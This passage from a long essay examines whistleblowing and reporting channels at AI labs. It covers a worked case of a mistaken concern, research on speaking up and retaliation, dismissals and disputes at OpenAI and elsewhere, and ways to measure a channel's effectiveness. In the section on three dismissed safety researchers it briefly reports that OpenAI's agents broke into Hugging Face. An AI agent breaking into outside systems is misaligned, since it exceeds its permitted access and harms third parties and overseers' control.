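Now suppose that both reviews took place, but Tom cannot see the approvals because the project was confidential and they are in a restricted system. The lab does the same things on days 0 and 1, because it cannot yet tell which case it has. Suspending Ruth on day 1 would have humiliated her even though she had followed every rule.

The investigator has access to the restricted system and finds the approvals on day 2. The lab lifts both restrictions that day. The case lead tells Ruth in writing that the concern was mistaken and apologises for the disruption. The case lead also tells the second approver and everyone else who knew about the restrictions that the concern was mistaken. If Ruth's project slipped by a day, its record should say that the lab caused the delay.

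The investigator should not interview the rest of the team to look for other problems. The lab also can't order a medical assessment, because it knows only that Ruth is tired and has no objective evidence that she can't do her job. Her manager can ask how she is and offer to move a deadline, as a good manager would for anyone.

Tom also needs a prompt answer, or he may keep believing that Ruth broke the rules and tell others so. The case lead can tell Tom that the reviews exist in a system he can't see, and thank him for raising the question. His belief was reasonable and his dates were accurate, so the mistake should not appear in his performance review. Engineers could then make the ordinary log show that a restricted approval exists without revealing what it covers.

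The case lead removes Ruth's name from the restricted list and seals the report until the lab can lawfully delete it. Someone still speaks to both of them on days 60 and 90. Ruth might have lost a role because a colleague remembers the restriction but never heard that it was a mistake.

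## Retaliation, culture and the willingness to report

If Tom is on a duller project a month after his report, his teammates may conclude that reporting a colleague is dangerous, even if they never read the report. If nothing happens to him, they probably won't notice. Staff rarely know how often their employer retaliates, so they judge the risk from the last case they heard about. Confidentiality hides most of the cases that end well, so the cases staff hear about are worse than average.

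In a study published in 2008, A. J. Brown and colleagues surveyed 7,663 Australian public servants in 118 agencies. About 22% of those who had reported wrongdoing said that managers or co-workers had treated them badly for it. That is a serious risk, but probably much lower than people would guess from famous whistleblower cases alone. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the survey went to people who still had their jobs.

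### Research on culture and speaking up

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, defined *psychological safety* in 1999 as a shared belief that a team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a colleague. She studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company and asked members questions such as whether their team held mistakes against people. Teams that felt safer asked for help and discussed their errors more often.

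Later studies have mostly agreed. In 2017, Lance Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. Psychological safety had a correlation of about 0.5 with sharing information and about 0.6 with learning behaviour, which are strong associations for workplace research. But many of the studies measured both with one questionnaire, which may have inflated the correlations because a cheerful respondent may rate everything highly. The results also may not extend to reporting misconduct, since reporting a teammate to compliance is much harder than telling a teammate about a bug.

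Whether employees speak up seems to depend a great deal on their manager. James Detert and Ethan Burris surveyed 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain for a 2007 paper. Employees who thought their manager was open to ideas spoke up more, and the statistical analysis suggested that this was because they felt safer. However, these employees were suggesting improvements to the restaurant, not reporting anyone.

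Muel Kaptein's 2011 study deals more directly with reporting. He used a survey of 5,065 working Americans to relate the ethical culture of their organisations to what they would do if they saw wrongdoing. His measure of culture included whether managers set a good example, whether staff can discuss moral problems openly, and whether the organisation punishes misconduct. Several of these were associated with a greater intention to confront the wrongdoer, tell management or call a hotline, and a lower intention to do nothing or go outside the organisation. So a lab that wants to avoid publicity about its problems has a selfish reason to improve its culture.

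Intentions to report are a poor guide to behaviour, however. In a 2005 meta-analysis of whistleblowing, Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totalling 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more strongly related to whether people said they would report than to whether they had reported. The earlier survey of US federal employees found the same gap for fear of reprisal. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran also concluded that the workplace might be the best predictor of retaliation. That is encouraging for a lab, because it can change how its managers behave more easily than who notices a problem.

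None of these studies randomly assigned people to a good or bad culture, so it is unclear whether employees speak up because they feel safe or feel safe because an earlier report went well. Feeling safe within a close team may also not lead to reports, because its members may talk frankly to each other about an exhausted friend and agree that nobody outside the team should know.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

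In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI governance, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity and carried his signature. OpenAI dropped the provision and released most former employees from their promises.

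The agreements show how the prospect of losing equity can keep people quiet even if nobody loses any. They restricted what people could say after leaving OpenAI, so they are not evidence of how the company handled internal reports. Still, an employee deciding whether to report a powerful colleague might reasonably wonder what else the company could do under its agreements.

In June 2024, 13 people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, they were seven former and four current OpenAI employees, and one current and one former employee of Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, and to create a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators. They also asked companies to support a culture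 of open criticism that still protected trade secrets, and not to retaliate against anyone who went public after the internal process had failed.

OpenAI replied that it already had ways for staff to raise concerns, including its anonymous hotline, which was then about two months old. The four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter all did so anonymously, which suggests that they did not trust the company not to retaliate. Their anonymity does not show that they had tried the hotline or that it had failed anyone. The signatories were worried about risks from the technology, so a channel that met all their demands might still be a bad place to report a colleague's exhaustion.

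### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what information they had allegedly leaked. Little is publicly known about Izmailov's side of the dispute.

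In a podcast that June, Aschenbrenner said he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers, after removing anything sensitive, and that this was normal practice at the company. He also said he had earlier sent board members a memo calling OpenAI's security inadequate, that HR had given him a warning over it, and that the company told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with many of his later claims.

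If Aschenbrenner is right, writing directly to the board did not protect him, because managers learned that he had done it. OpenAI's account is that he broke a rule for which anyone would have been dismissed. Both accounts could be partly true, since managers who are annoyed with an employee may look for a breach and find a real one. Outsiders would need to know whether OpenAI also dismissed people who shared similar documents but had never written to the board, and that information is not public.

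### The executive accused by a colleague

In another OpenAI case, the company dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in January 2026 after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. Thubron (2026), in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec*, adds that she had told colleagues the company's safeguards against child exploitation content were too weak.

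Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Neither the complaint nor the evidence for it is public.

The case shows how a channel for concerns about people can look retaliatory from outside. A lab must investigate a discrimination complaint even if the person accused has just opposed a product, because dissenters can mistreat colleagues like anyone else. But if the lab investigates in private and then dismisses the dissenter, it cannot convince sceptics that the timing was a coincidence. Sayidali and colleagues point out that hardly anyone could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that the remaining staff learn from this too.

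### The three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, the date given in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and was examining the incident.

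The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In September a news site published details of how OpenAI's newest model worked, and the company began looking for the leaker. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had contracted to help with its inquiry. About a week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

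OpenAI says the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a note in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found more than the researchers described in their own letter, and that OpenAI never dismisses people for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR each of the three had broken policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI has not published the evidence.

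The researchers deny ever giving confidential information to outsiders and call the stated reasons a pretext. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that managers told him in his exit call that he had been talking too much to safety organisations. Korbak says he heard only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that he received no dates or examples and nothing in writing. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the press.

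Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had needed access to that inbox for an earlier task and had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year before. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself. That is hard to reconcile with the reason Wang says she was given, though OpenAI may have had another reason that it has not disclosed.

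The three had promoted their views openly inside the company. Balesni had used an internal chat channel that included the chief scientist to share Greenblatt's proposal for keeping AI reasoning readable by humans, and had discussed a similar proposal of his own with a board member. OpenAI now says it agrees with the recommendations in the researchers' letter. Their arguments therefore reached people with power through ordinary routes. There is no public sign that any of them had used the formal hotline, so the case is weak evidence about how it works.

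The OpenAI case is better evidence of how an unexplained dismissal affects other employees. Korbak told the Journal that colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI staff that could confirm his account. But the effect would not depend on OpenAI's motive, because an employee who can't tell which act got a colleague fired will avoid everything that colleague did, including what was allowed. Balesni calls the dismissals pretextual, but he also said that part of him wished the cause had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. That cause would also have left his colleagues unsure which acts to avoid.

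The phone checks could also discourage people with no connection to METR. A personal device protects an anonymous reporter only if the employer never asks to see it. A lab that investigates leaks should promise in writing that it will never search for reports made through the channel, and should have an outside lawyer inspect any personal phones.

Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what the three had shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they wanted answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

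ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside evaluators on 16 November. The evaluators will be able to talk to the company's researchers and engineers, which gives staff some outsiders they clearly may speak to. One of the four, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can state that OpenAI declined to confirm something, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The evaluators will be studying models, so the agreements don't give anyone a new way to report a colleague.

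### Warnings that went nowhere

The doctors in the earlier survey were slightly more likely to cite the belief that nothing would happen than fear of retaliation as a reason for not reporting. OpenAI may have given its staff reason to believe that reporting changes nothing. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees emailed senior executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed quickly for the models to launch on time, according to a New York Times report in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The employees said no new security measures followed. OpenAI said that it takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them.

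Nobody seems to have punished the two employees. They were right and told the people in charge, but it made no difference, which may discourage others from reporting as much as a dismissal would. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, blames the attack on an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety and accountability. No court has tested that claim yet.

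Complaints of this kind have also come from outside OpenAI. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that a former xAI engineer sued the company in June 2026, claiming it had fired him for raising safety concerns. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* relays an Axios report in which several workers doubted that their managers took safety seriously. The public cases are a poor sample, though, because they leave out researchers who quietly reported a colleague and kept their jobs. They come mostly from one company, involve people willing to talk to journalists, and almost always concern models or company decisions.

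### Using a judgement channel against dissenters

A channel for judgement concerns gives a hostile manager a new way to retaliate. A company needs at least the appearance of a leak to dismiss a researcher for leaking, but it can question a researcher's judgement if colleagues simply find them agitated, obsessive or hard to work with. People who believe their employer is endangering the public are often all of these. Nobody has publicly accused an AI lab of having a dissenter declared unfit, but there are well-documented cases elsewhere.

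Karlene Petitt, a pilot at Delta Air Lines, gave executives a long report on safety problems in January 2016. Within two months the airline had taken her off flying duty and referred her for a psychiatric examination. A doctor chosen by Delta diagnosed bipolar disorder. Specialists at the Mayo Clinic and a third examiner found that she did not have it, and she eventually returned to flying. Delta said it had acted out of concern for safety, after an employee who interviewed Petitt about her complaints reported that she had made worrying statements. In December 2020 a judge at the US Department of Labor ruled that the airline had retaliated against her. The judge awarded her $500,000 in compensation, plus back pay. The department's review board upheld the finding of retaliation in 2022.

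The procedure Delta had used was in its pilots' contract for good reasons. The Germanwings crash had happened less than a year before Petitt's report, and an airline that ignored a troubled pilot would have deserved severe criticism. The fitness-for-duty assessment recommended earlier for AI labs is the same kind of tool.

Adrian Schoolcraft, a New York police officer, had told investigators that his precinct was recording serious crimes as minor ones. On 31 October 2009 he went home early from his shift, saying he was ill. Senior officers came to his flat, declared him emotionally disturbed and had him taken to a hospital, which kept him on a psychiatric ward for six days. He recorded much of the encounter. An internal police inquiry later confirmed many of his claims about the crime figures, and the city settled his lawsuit for $600,000 in 2015 without admitting wrongdoing.

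Lawmakers have responded to cases like these, mainly to protect government workers. Since 1994, American law has counted an order for psychiatric testing as a personnel action, like a demotion, so a federal manager breaks the law by issuing one because an employee blew the whistle. Federal agencies can generally order a psychiatric examination only if a medical one has found no physical explanation for the behaviour, or if the job's medical standards require it. In 1992 Congress barred commanders from using mental health referrals to punish members of the armed forces who reported wrongdoing. These rules do not apply to private AI labs, whose staff would depend mainly on the disability law described earlier, which requires objective evidence before an employer orders an examination, and on whichever whistleblower law fits their report.

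A lab could add safeguards of its own. The table applies four of them to the two cases.

| Safeguard | Petitt | Schoolcraft | How a hostile manager might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside reviewer approves any assessment of someone who has recently raised a concern | Probably helps, since the referral followed her report so closely | No help, because officers treated the case as an emergency | Declare an emergency |
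| The reviewer looks for errors in the person's work that predate the concern | Probably helps, since the referral did not rest on her flying | Might help | Start a file on every critic early |
| A neutral body chooses the examiner | Helps, since other examiners rejected the diagnosis | Little help, because the hospital heard the police account first | Give the examiner a one-sided history |
| Someone independent reviews every emergency measure within 48 hours | Little help, as her case moved slowly | Could have shortened his stay | Withhold records until the deadline has passed |

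No single safeguard would have been enough in both cases, so a lab needs all four. Using an outside doctor also does not make a review independent. Delta's examiner did not work for the airline, but the airline had chosen him and given him his information.

The reviewer should mainly ask whether the lab would do the same to someone who behaved the same way but agreed with management. If three researchers sent angry messages at midnight and nobody questioned their fitness, the lab can't single out a fourth who did the same and also wrote to the board. The rule should cover disciplinary cases as well as medical ones, because all of OpenAI's stated reasons in the public disputes concerned conduct. It should not delay a temporary limit on access to model weights. Someone who has raised a valid concern may also be exhausted, sometimes because of how the lab has treated them, and can still make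 a dangerous mistake.

Finding out who has recently raised a concern creates a privacy problem. If the case lead asks for a list of these people, one more person learns their names. An outside lawyer could hold the list instead and take over any case whose subject is on it, without saying why. The lawyer could also take some other cases at random, so that colleagues can't infer that everyone under outside review has raised a concern. Suppose a large lab handles 50 reports about researchers in a year, and five of the subjects have recently raised a concern. If the lawyer reviews those five cases and five others chosen at random, there is only an even chance that a subject under outside review has raised a concern, and the lab pays for ten reviews instead of five.

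The rule needs a clear definition of a concern. Researchers object to technical decisions every day, and if every objection counted, nearly all cases would go to the lawyer. The lab could limit the rule to concerns raised through a listed route, or in writing to an executive or director, within the past 12 months. Somebody who expects to be reported might file their own concern first to protect themselves, but they would gain little because the review changes who decides the case, not the evidence.

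### Whether to report internally first

Some whistleblower lawyers advise employees to avoid internal channels. They argue that an internal report warns the wrongdoer, gives the employer time to destroy evidence or build a case against the reporter, and may forfeit legal protection. On the last point, the US Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the anti-retaliation provision of the Dodd-Frank Act protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An employee who tells only their boss about a fraud has to rely on other laws, which may have short deadlines. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, gives them 180 days to file a retaliation complaint.

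Advocates of this advice also cite a figure that more than 90% of retaliation cases involve people who reported internally. The figure is almost no help in judging which route is riskier, because nearly everyone who reports does so internally. The Ethics Resource Center, an American research group, found in a 2012 analysis of its national survey that only 2% of people who reported misconduct had gone solely to outsiders. At that rate, 980 of every 1,000 reporters told somebody inside at some point and 20 told only outsiders. If 20% of each group suffered retaliation, there would be 196 cases in the first group and four in the second, so 98% of cases would involve an internal report even though the risk was identical. If going outside were twice as risky, the share would still be 96%.

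To compare the risks of internal and external reporting, researchers need the rate of retaliation within each group. There is some evidence that external reporters fare worse. In a 1998 study of 33 whistleblowers, Terry Dworkin and Melissa Baucus found that those who reported externally were more effective in changing their organisations but suffered more extensive retaliation. However, all 33 had been wrongfully dismissed, so the study can't show how likely either group was to lose their jobs. People also tend to report more serious matters externally, which might provoke harsher retaliation however they are reported.

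The best advice for someone concerned about a colleague depends on who the colleague is and what they have done. The lawyers' warning makes sense for someone who has evidence that an executive is falsifying safety results, since the people who run the internal channel may answer to that executive. It makes much less sense for someone worried about a teammate's exhaustion, which an outside report would expose for no benefit. An employee who is unsure which situation they are in should talk to their own lawyer before reporting. A confident lab would include this advice in its policy and pay for the first consultation.

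Reporters also face a trade-off between secrecy and proof. To win a retaliation case, they normally have to show that the people who punished them knew or suspected that they had reported. Eslinger (2026), in *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit*, describes a November 2026 ruling that let a case proceed because WhatsApp's former head of cybersecurity had plausibly alleged, in his third amended complaint, that Meta's executives knew about or suspected his reports. Somebody who stays anonymous is harder to punish but would struggle to prove that the company had guessed who they were. A confidential report leaves a dated record with a named recipient. Reporters should keep their own note of when and to whom they reported, but they should not take confidential documents home, because that could give the lab a legitimate reason to dismiss them.

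### What leaders can do

**Leaders should respond where staff can see it.** After the inquiry into Ruth, the lab began blocking any training run that lacked two approvals. It could tell everyone that a colleague's report led to the change, without mentioning Ruth or Tom. In a lab of 60 people, a prompt announcement would identify them both, so the lab should wait a few months and describe several cases together. If leaders decide not to act on a warning, they should explain why to the person who gave it. That would have been a better answer to the two OpenAI employees than a reminder of the launch date.

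Leaders can also show that they can take criticism. In a field experiment published in 2022, Constantinos Coutifaris and Adam Grant randomly assigned some managers to ask their teams for feedback and others to tell their teams about criticism they had received. A year later, only the teams whose managers had shared criticism felt safer. The experiment measured how people felt about their teams, not whether they reported anyone, but the method takes almost no time or money. A research director could begin a meeting with "I was told in my last review that I cut people off, and two of you have told me the same".

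Researchers at the large labs can hold shares worth far more than their salaries, so a promise to protect their jobs is not enough. The lab should state in every contract that nobody can lose vested equity for what they say, and that former employees can sell shares on the same terms as current ones, because shares in a private company are worth little to someone who can't sell them. Unvested shares need protection too. A researcher due $400,000 of stock on 1 March would lose all of it if dismissed on 20 February. An independent director should therefore have to approve the dismissal of anyone who has made a report in the past two years, and the shares should keep vesting until the director decides. The director should also make sure that the person receives specific written reasons, which Korbak says he never got.

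Retaliation is often slow, and a check 90 days after a report would miss a poor review in month ten. Whoever holds the list of reporters could compare each person's pay rises, ratings and promotions with those of similar colleagues for two years. With only eight reporters in a year, an average would be meaningless, because two departures could easily be chance. The list-holder would have to look at each case and ask the person what has changed, since being kept off a good project will not appear in payroll records. They should also tell reporters about these checks in advance and let them opt out, because some will not want further attention.

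**Asking for help should be normal.** In a 2022 survey by William Hoffman and colleagues, 56% of 3,765 pilots said they had avoided health care because they feared losing their medical certificate. The pilots volunteered for the survey, so the true share may well be lower. Researchers will do the same if they think they could lose access to the weights for seeing a counsellor. The lab can't promise that nobody who asks for help will lose access, but it can promise that asking will never be the reason. When a restriction is necessary, the lab and the researcher can agree on a review date the day it begins. Senior people should use the same arrangements. If a research director hands over their approvals for two weeks, says it is because they have not been sleeping, and then gets them back, junior researchers will have seen that asking for help is safe.

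## Measuring whether the channel works

A lab will want to count the reports its channel receives, but the count is hard to interpret. In 2017, 21st Century Fox responded to claims that it had ignored a television host's misconduct by saying that no employee had ever reported misconduct on its anonymous hotline. People familiar with the company said that nobody there discussed having a hotline. The company then said that the hotline had existed for more than a decade but it had only recently begun to "highlight" it to staff, according to a New York Times report cited by Soltes (2018) in *The Difficulty of Being Good*.

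The number of reports is hard to interpret, because a low count may mean few problems or little trust in the channel, while a high count may mean a lab in trouble or one where people trust the channel with small worries. ASIC (2025), Australia's corporate regulator, surveyed 134 companies and found that 30 had received no reports in a year, including six with more than 2,500 employees. It noted that managers at such companies may be resolving problems early, but urged the companies to check whether staff knew about the channel and trusted it.

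### Report volume and later lawsuits

The best evidence that a high number of reports can be a good sign is Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), which analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. Firms with more reports had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts involved were smaller.

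In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the two researchers gave effect sizes from an earlier draft that covered more than 900 companies. When a firm's use of its reporting system was one standard deviation higher, it had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. The draft combined three indicators of use, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the number of reports.

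Firms with more reports had fewer lawsuits, which suggests that reports don't mainly reflect wrongdoing. But the study can't show that the reports prevented any lawsuits, because competent managers may both encourage reports and avoid being sued. In the draft, the firms that used their systems most were also more profitable, and Financial Advisor's *Whistleblowing Can Signal That Your Firm Is Doing Something Right* cautions that larger and more profitable firms have more to spend on governance. All the firms were customers of one hotline vendor, NAVEX, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*.

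The study gives an AI lab good reason not to treat a rise in reports as bad news. It doesn't give the lab a number to aim for, and lawsuits are a poor measure of whether anyone noticed that a researcher was exhausted.

### What happened when a researcher tested the hotlines

Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested corporate hotlines by sending four inquiries about possible misconduct to each of nearly 250 large US firms. The inquiries concerned a favour for a local politician, invoices that a supervisor wanted to hold back, a colleague photographed at a neo-Nazi rally, and a manager who gave a client's account to staff who drank with the client.

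*Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020) reports that about one firm in five had an obstacle such as a disconnected phone line, a web link to the wrong page or an email address that rejected messages. About 10% did not respond in a timely manner, which in the 2018 version meant within 14 days. One firm's "anonymous" email address accepted messages only from identifiable company accounts. At another, the employee who answered the phone said it was the wrong number, then used caller ID to ring back and offer to take an anonymous report.

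Prompt replies were not always reliable. Soltes asked whether a firm could let a school use its car park at the request of a city council member, who might later influence zoning decisions about the firm's property. Forty-six firms gave a definite answer without asking for more information. About half said yes and the rest said no, some because their bribery rules forbade it.

The tests probably overstate how well hotlines work at companies in general, since they covered large firms, which are more likely to have compliance departments. Soltes also couldn't see what happened inside the firms, and a hotline can work while nobody investigates the calls. He quotes a manager at the security company ADT, who found that more than seven calls over two years had pointed to the same theft scheme. The scheme cost the company over $100,000, and the manager thought a proper investigation of the first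 call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

### Six measures

A lab could track the measures below, separately for conduct and judgement concerns where it has enough cases.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 staff | Reports by every route, divided by the number of staff, times 100 | It rises with trust and with trouble |
| Share anonymous | Anonymous reports divided by all reports | A low share may mean trust, or that frightened people don't report |
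| Time to first reply | Median working days until a person, not a machine, replies | A quick reply may be careless |
| Share substantiated | Closed reports that the inquiry confirmed, divided by all closed reports | A shallow inquiry confirms little, and a high threshold for reporting inflates the share |
| Reporters' careers a year later | Departures, pay and ratings compared with those of similar colleagues | The numbers are tiny, and the lab can't follow anonymous reporters |
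| Silence rate | Staff who had a serious concern but told nobody able to act, divided by all staff who had one | It misses people who noticed nothing or were afraid to answer |

The latest large benchmark is NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026*, which covers 2.37 million reports received by 4,052 organisations in 2025. The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, substantiated 44% and took 28 days to close a case. NAVEX sells reporting systems, so it benefits if boards take a high number of reports as a sign that a channel works.

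The NAVEX figure for report volume is a poor guide for a small lab, because the sample excludes organisations with fewer than 10 reports in the year. A lab with 60 staff would need almost 17 reports per 100 staff to be included. The figure also depends on what an organisation records. The median was 2.36 reports per 100 staff where organisations tracked every route, including conversations with managers, and 1.06 where they tracked only web forms and hotlines.

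ASIC found a much lower median of 0.22 per 100 employees. At that rate, a lab with 2,000 staff would receive four or five reports a year, compared with 33 at NAVEX's rate. ASIC warns that the definitions differ. About half of the reports in NAVEX's data concern workplace conduct, such as harassment, and none of its main categories covers failing judgement. A lab therefore can't use either figure to estimate how many reports about judgement to expect.

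Safecall (2026), another hotline vendor, reports that 56% of cases were anonymous. The share of anonymous reports varies with what staff are told as well as with how safe they feel. Soltes found that 13% of firms explicitly discouraged anonymity, which may lower the share without making anybody feel safer. In ASIC's survey, the companies with the smallest share of anonymous reports had the highest median rate of reporting. This is consistent with people giving their names when they trust a channel, but only nine companies were in that group.

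The substantiation rate is the measure most likely to do harm if it becomes a target. In the earlier worked example, a single report meant about a 20% chance that the researcher was seriously impaired, so a lab that confirmed only one judgement concern in five could be doing what it should. If managers had to raise that share, they would discourage early reports. A speed target is also risky, because investigators who have to hurry may well miss things. The four companies in ASIC's survey whose investigations averaged under three weeks substantiated 15% of reports, while slower groups substantiated between 26% and 33%, though four companies are too few to prove anything.

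It is hard to draw statistical conclusions from reporters' careers when there are so few reporters. If 10% of a lab's researchers leave in an ordinary year, there is about a 19% chance that at least two of eight reporters will leave within a year, even without retaliation.

The silence rate is the most useful of the six because it includes people who never used the channel. An outside firm could ask all staff in an anonymous survey, "In the past 12 months, did you have a serious concern about a colleague's conduct or judgement, and whom did you tell?" The possible answers should include "only friends" and "nobody". In the 2010 survey, roughly half of the US federal employees who had seen wrongdoing stayed silent by this definition. ASIC found that 58% of companies had gone the past year without asking their staff about the programme or about speaking up.

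### When an empty inbox means something

A board can use the survey to estimate how surprised it should be by a year without reports. Suppose 24 of a lab's 800 staff say they had a serious concern about a colleague's judgement. If the lab assumes that three people noticed each case, the concerns are about eight colleagues. If a working channel would receive reports about half of them, the lab should expect reports about four people a year.

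If reports arrive independently at a steady average rate, a Poisson model puts the chance of receiving none at e^−λ, where λ is the number of reports the lab expects. With four expected reports, that chance is about 2%. A lab with 200 staff and the same rates would expect one report, and its chance of receiving none that year is about 37%.

To estimate the probability that the channel works, the board can't rely on the 2% figure alone. It also has to consider how often a failing channel would produce an empty year. Suppose the board initially considers the channel equally likely to be working or failing, and assumes that a failing channel loses seven in eight reports. At the larger lab, a failing channel would have a 61% chance of receiving nothing, so after an empty year the board should put the chance of failure at about 97%. At the smaller lab, the same reasoning gives a 71% chance of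 failure, a modest rise from 50%.

These results depend on the estimate of four reports, which could easily be off by half because it relies on survey answers and guesses about overlap. Concerns also tend to cluster, for instance around a stressful release, so years with few or no reports are more common than the model implies. Managers may also have dealt with several cases without recording them.

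As a rough rule, a board should worry about an empty inbox once the lab would have expected at least three reports by then, because the chance of receiving none is 5% or less. The larger lab reaches that point within a year and the smaller one after three years. The board should write down its expected number before the year begins, because after a quiet year it may be tempted to conclude that nobody had anything to report. If the inbox stays empty, the board should ask managers what they handled informally, repeat the survey and test the channel.

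### Test reports and exercises

The easiest test is for somebody outside compliance to try the channel every quarter. They should open each link and call each number from a personal device away from the office, send a message, and log back in to read the reply. This takes an afternoon and would catch most of the obstacles that Soltes found.

A full test follows an invented report through the whole process. An independent director could commission one each year. The report should never name an employee who hasn't agreed to take part, because a false accusation could stay on that person's record and lead the lab to remove their access. Instead, a volunteer could play the subject, using a dummy project that deliberately lacks two approvals. An outside lawyer who knows about the test would stop it before anyone called the police or restricted real work. The director could then compare the response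 with the lab's own time limits, such as one working day to acknowledge a report.

Test reports carry legal and practical risks. Lawyers at Soltes's university worried that invented allegations could count as fraudulent misrepresentation, so he asked about hypothetical conduct, with words such as "suppose", and didn't answer follow-up questions. A lab that tests its own channel with its board's approval should face less legal risk, but the tests still take up investigators' time. Investigators also need to know that some reports are tests, and that they must treat every report as real until the director tells them otherwise.

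A tabletop exercise can cover emergencies that would be too dangerous to fake. The people named in the procedure might be told that it is 11 p.m. on a Saturday, a researcher is copying weights, the head of security is the researcher's co-author and the compliance officer on duty isn't answering. They have to decide who will cut off access, and then actually reach that person. In another exercise, three case leads could classify the same written report separately and compare their answers. Given how evenly firms split over the council member's request, the case leads may well disagree.

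These exercises test the people who receive reports. They can't show whether a frightened colleague would send one, so a lab also needs the survey.

### Publishing results without identifying anyone

Some companies in other industries publish statistics about whistleblowing cases. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page that urges labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which did so.

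A small lab has to be more careful about the figures it publishes. If a lab with 60 staff says that it received three reports last year and that one led to a departure, everybody will know who left. When ASIC compared the teams that investigate reports, it gave averages only for types of team that at least five companies used. A lab could similarly publish "fewer than five" instead of an exact number. It also has to make sure readers can't work out a hidden figure by subtraction. For example, a total of seven reports, six of them about conduct, reveals one judgement concern.

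Combining three years of reports helps, as long as the periods don't overlap. If the lab publishes a total for 2026 to 2028 and another for 2027 to 2029, a reader who knows the 2026 figure can calculate the 2029 figure. Several small labs could also send their figures to a trusted outside body that publishes only the combined results.

A lab of any size can publish results that identify nobody, such as the date of its last test report, how long the reply took, what was broken and when it was fixed. Directors can see more detail than the public, including in the quarterly reports that SB 53 requires, but in a lab of 60 people they too may recognise those involved.

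### What outside ratings cover

AIWI rates companies on three levels of transparency. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than the existence of a policy. Level 1 requires a public policy that covers topics such as investigation procedures, deadlines and appeals. Level 2 requires evidence of results, such as how many reports the company resolved, how satisfied reporters were, what share of them later left, and whether staff know about the system and trust it. Of the six companies in AIWI's table, only OpenAI reaches Level 1 and none reaches Level 2. The table appears to predate the partial policy that Anthropic published in December 2025.

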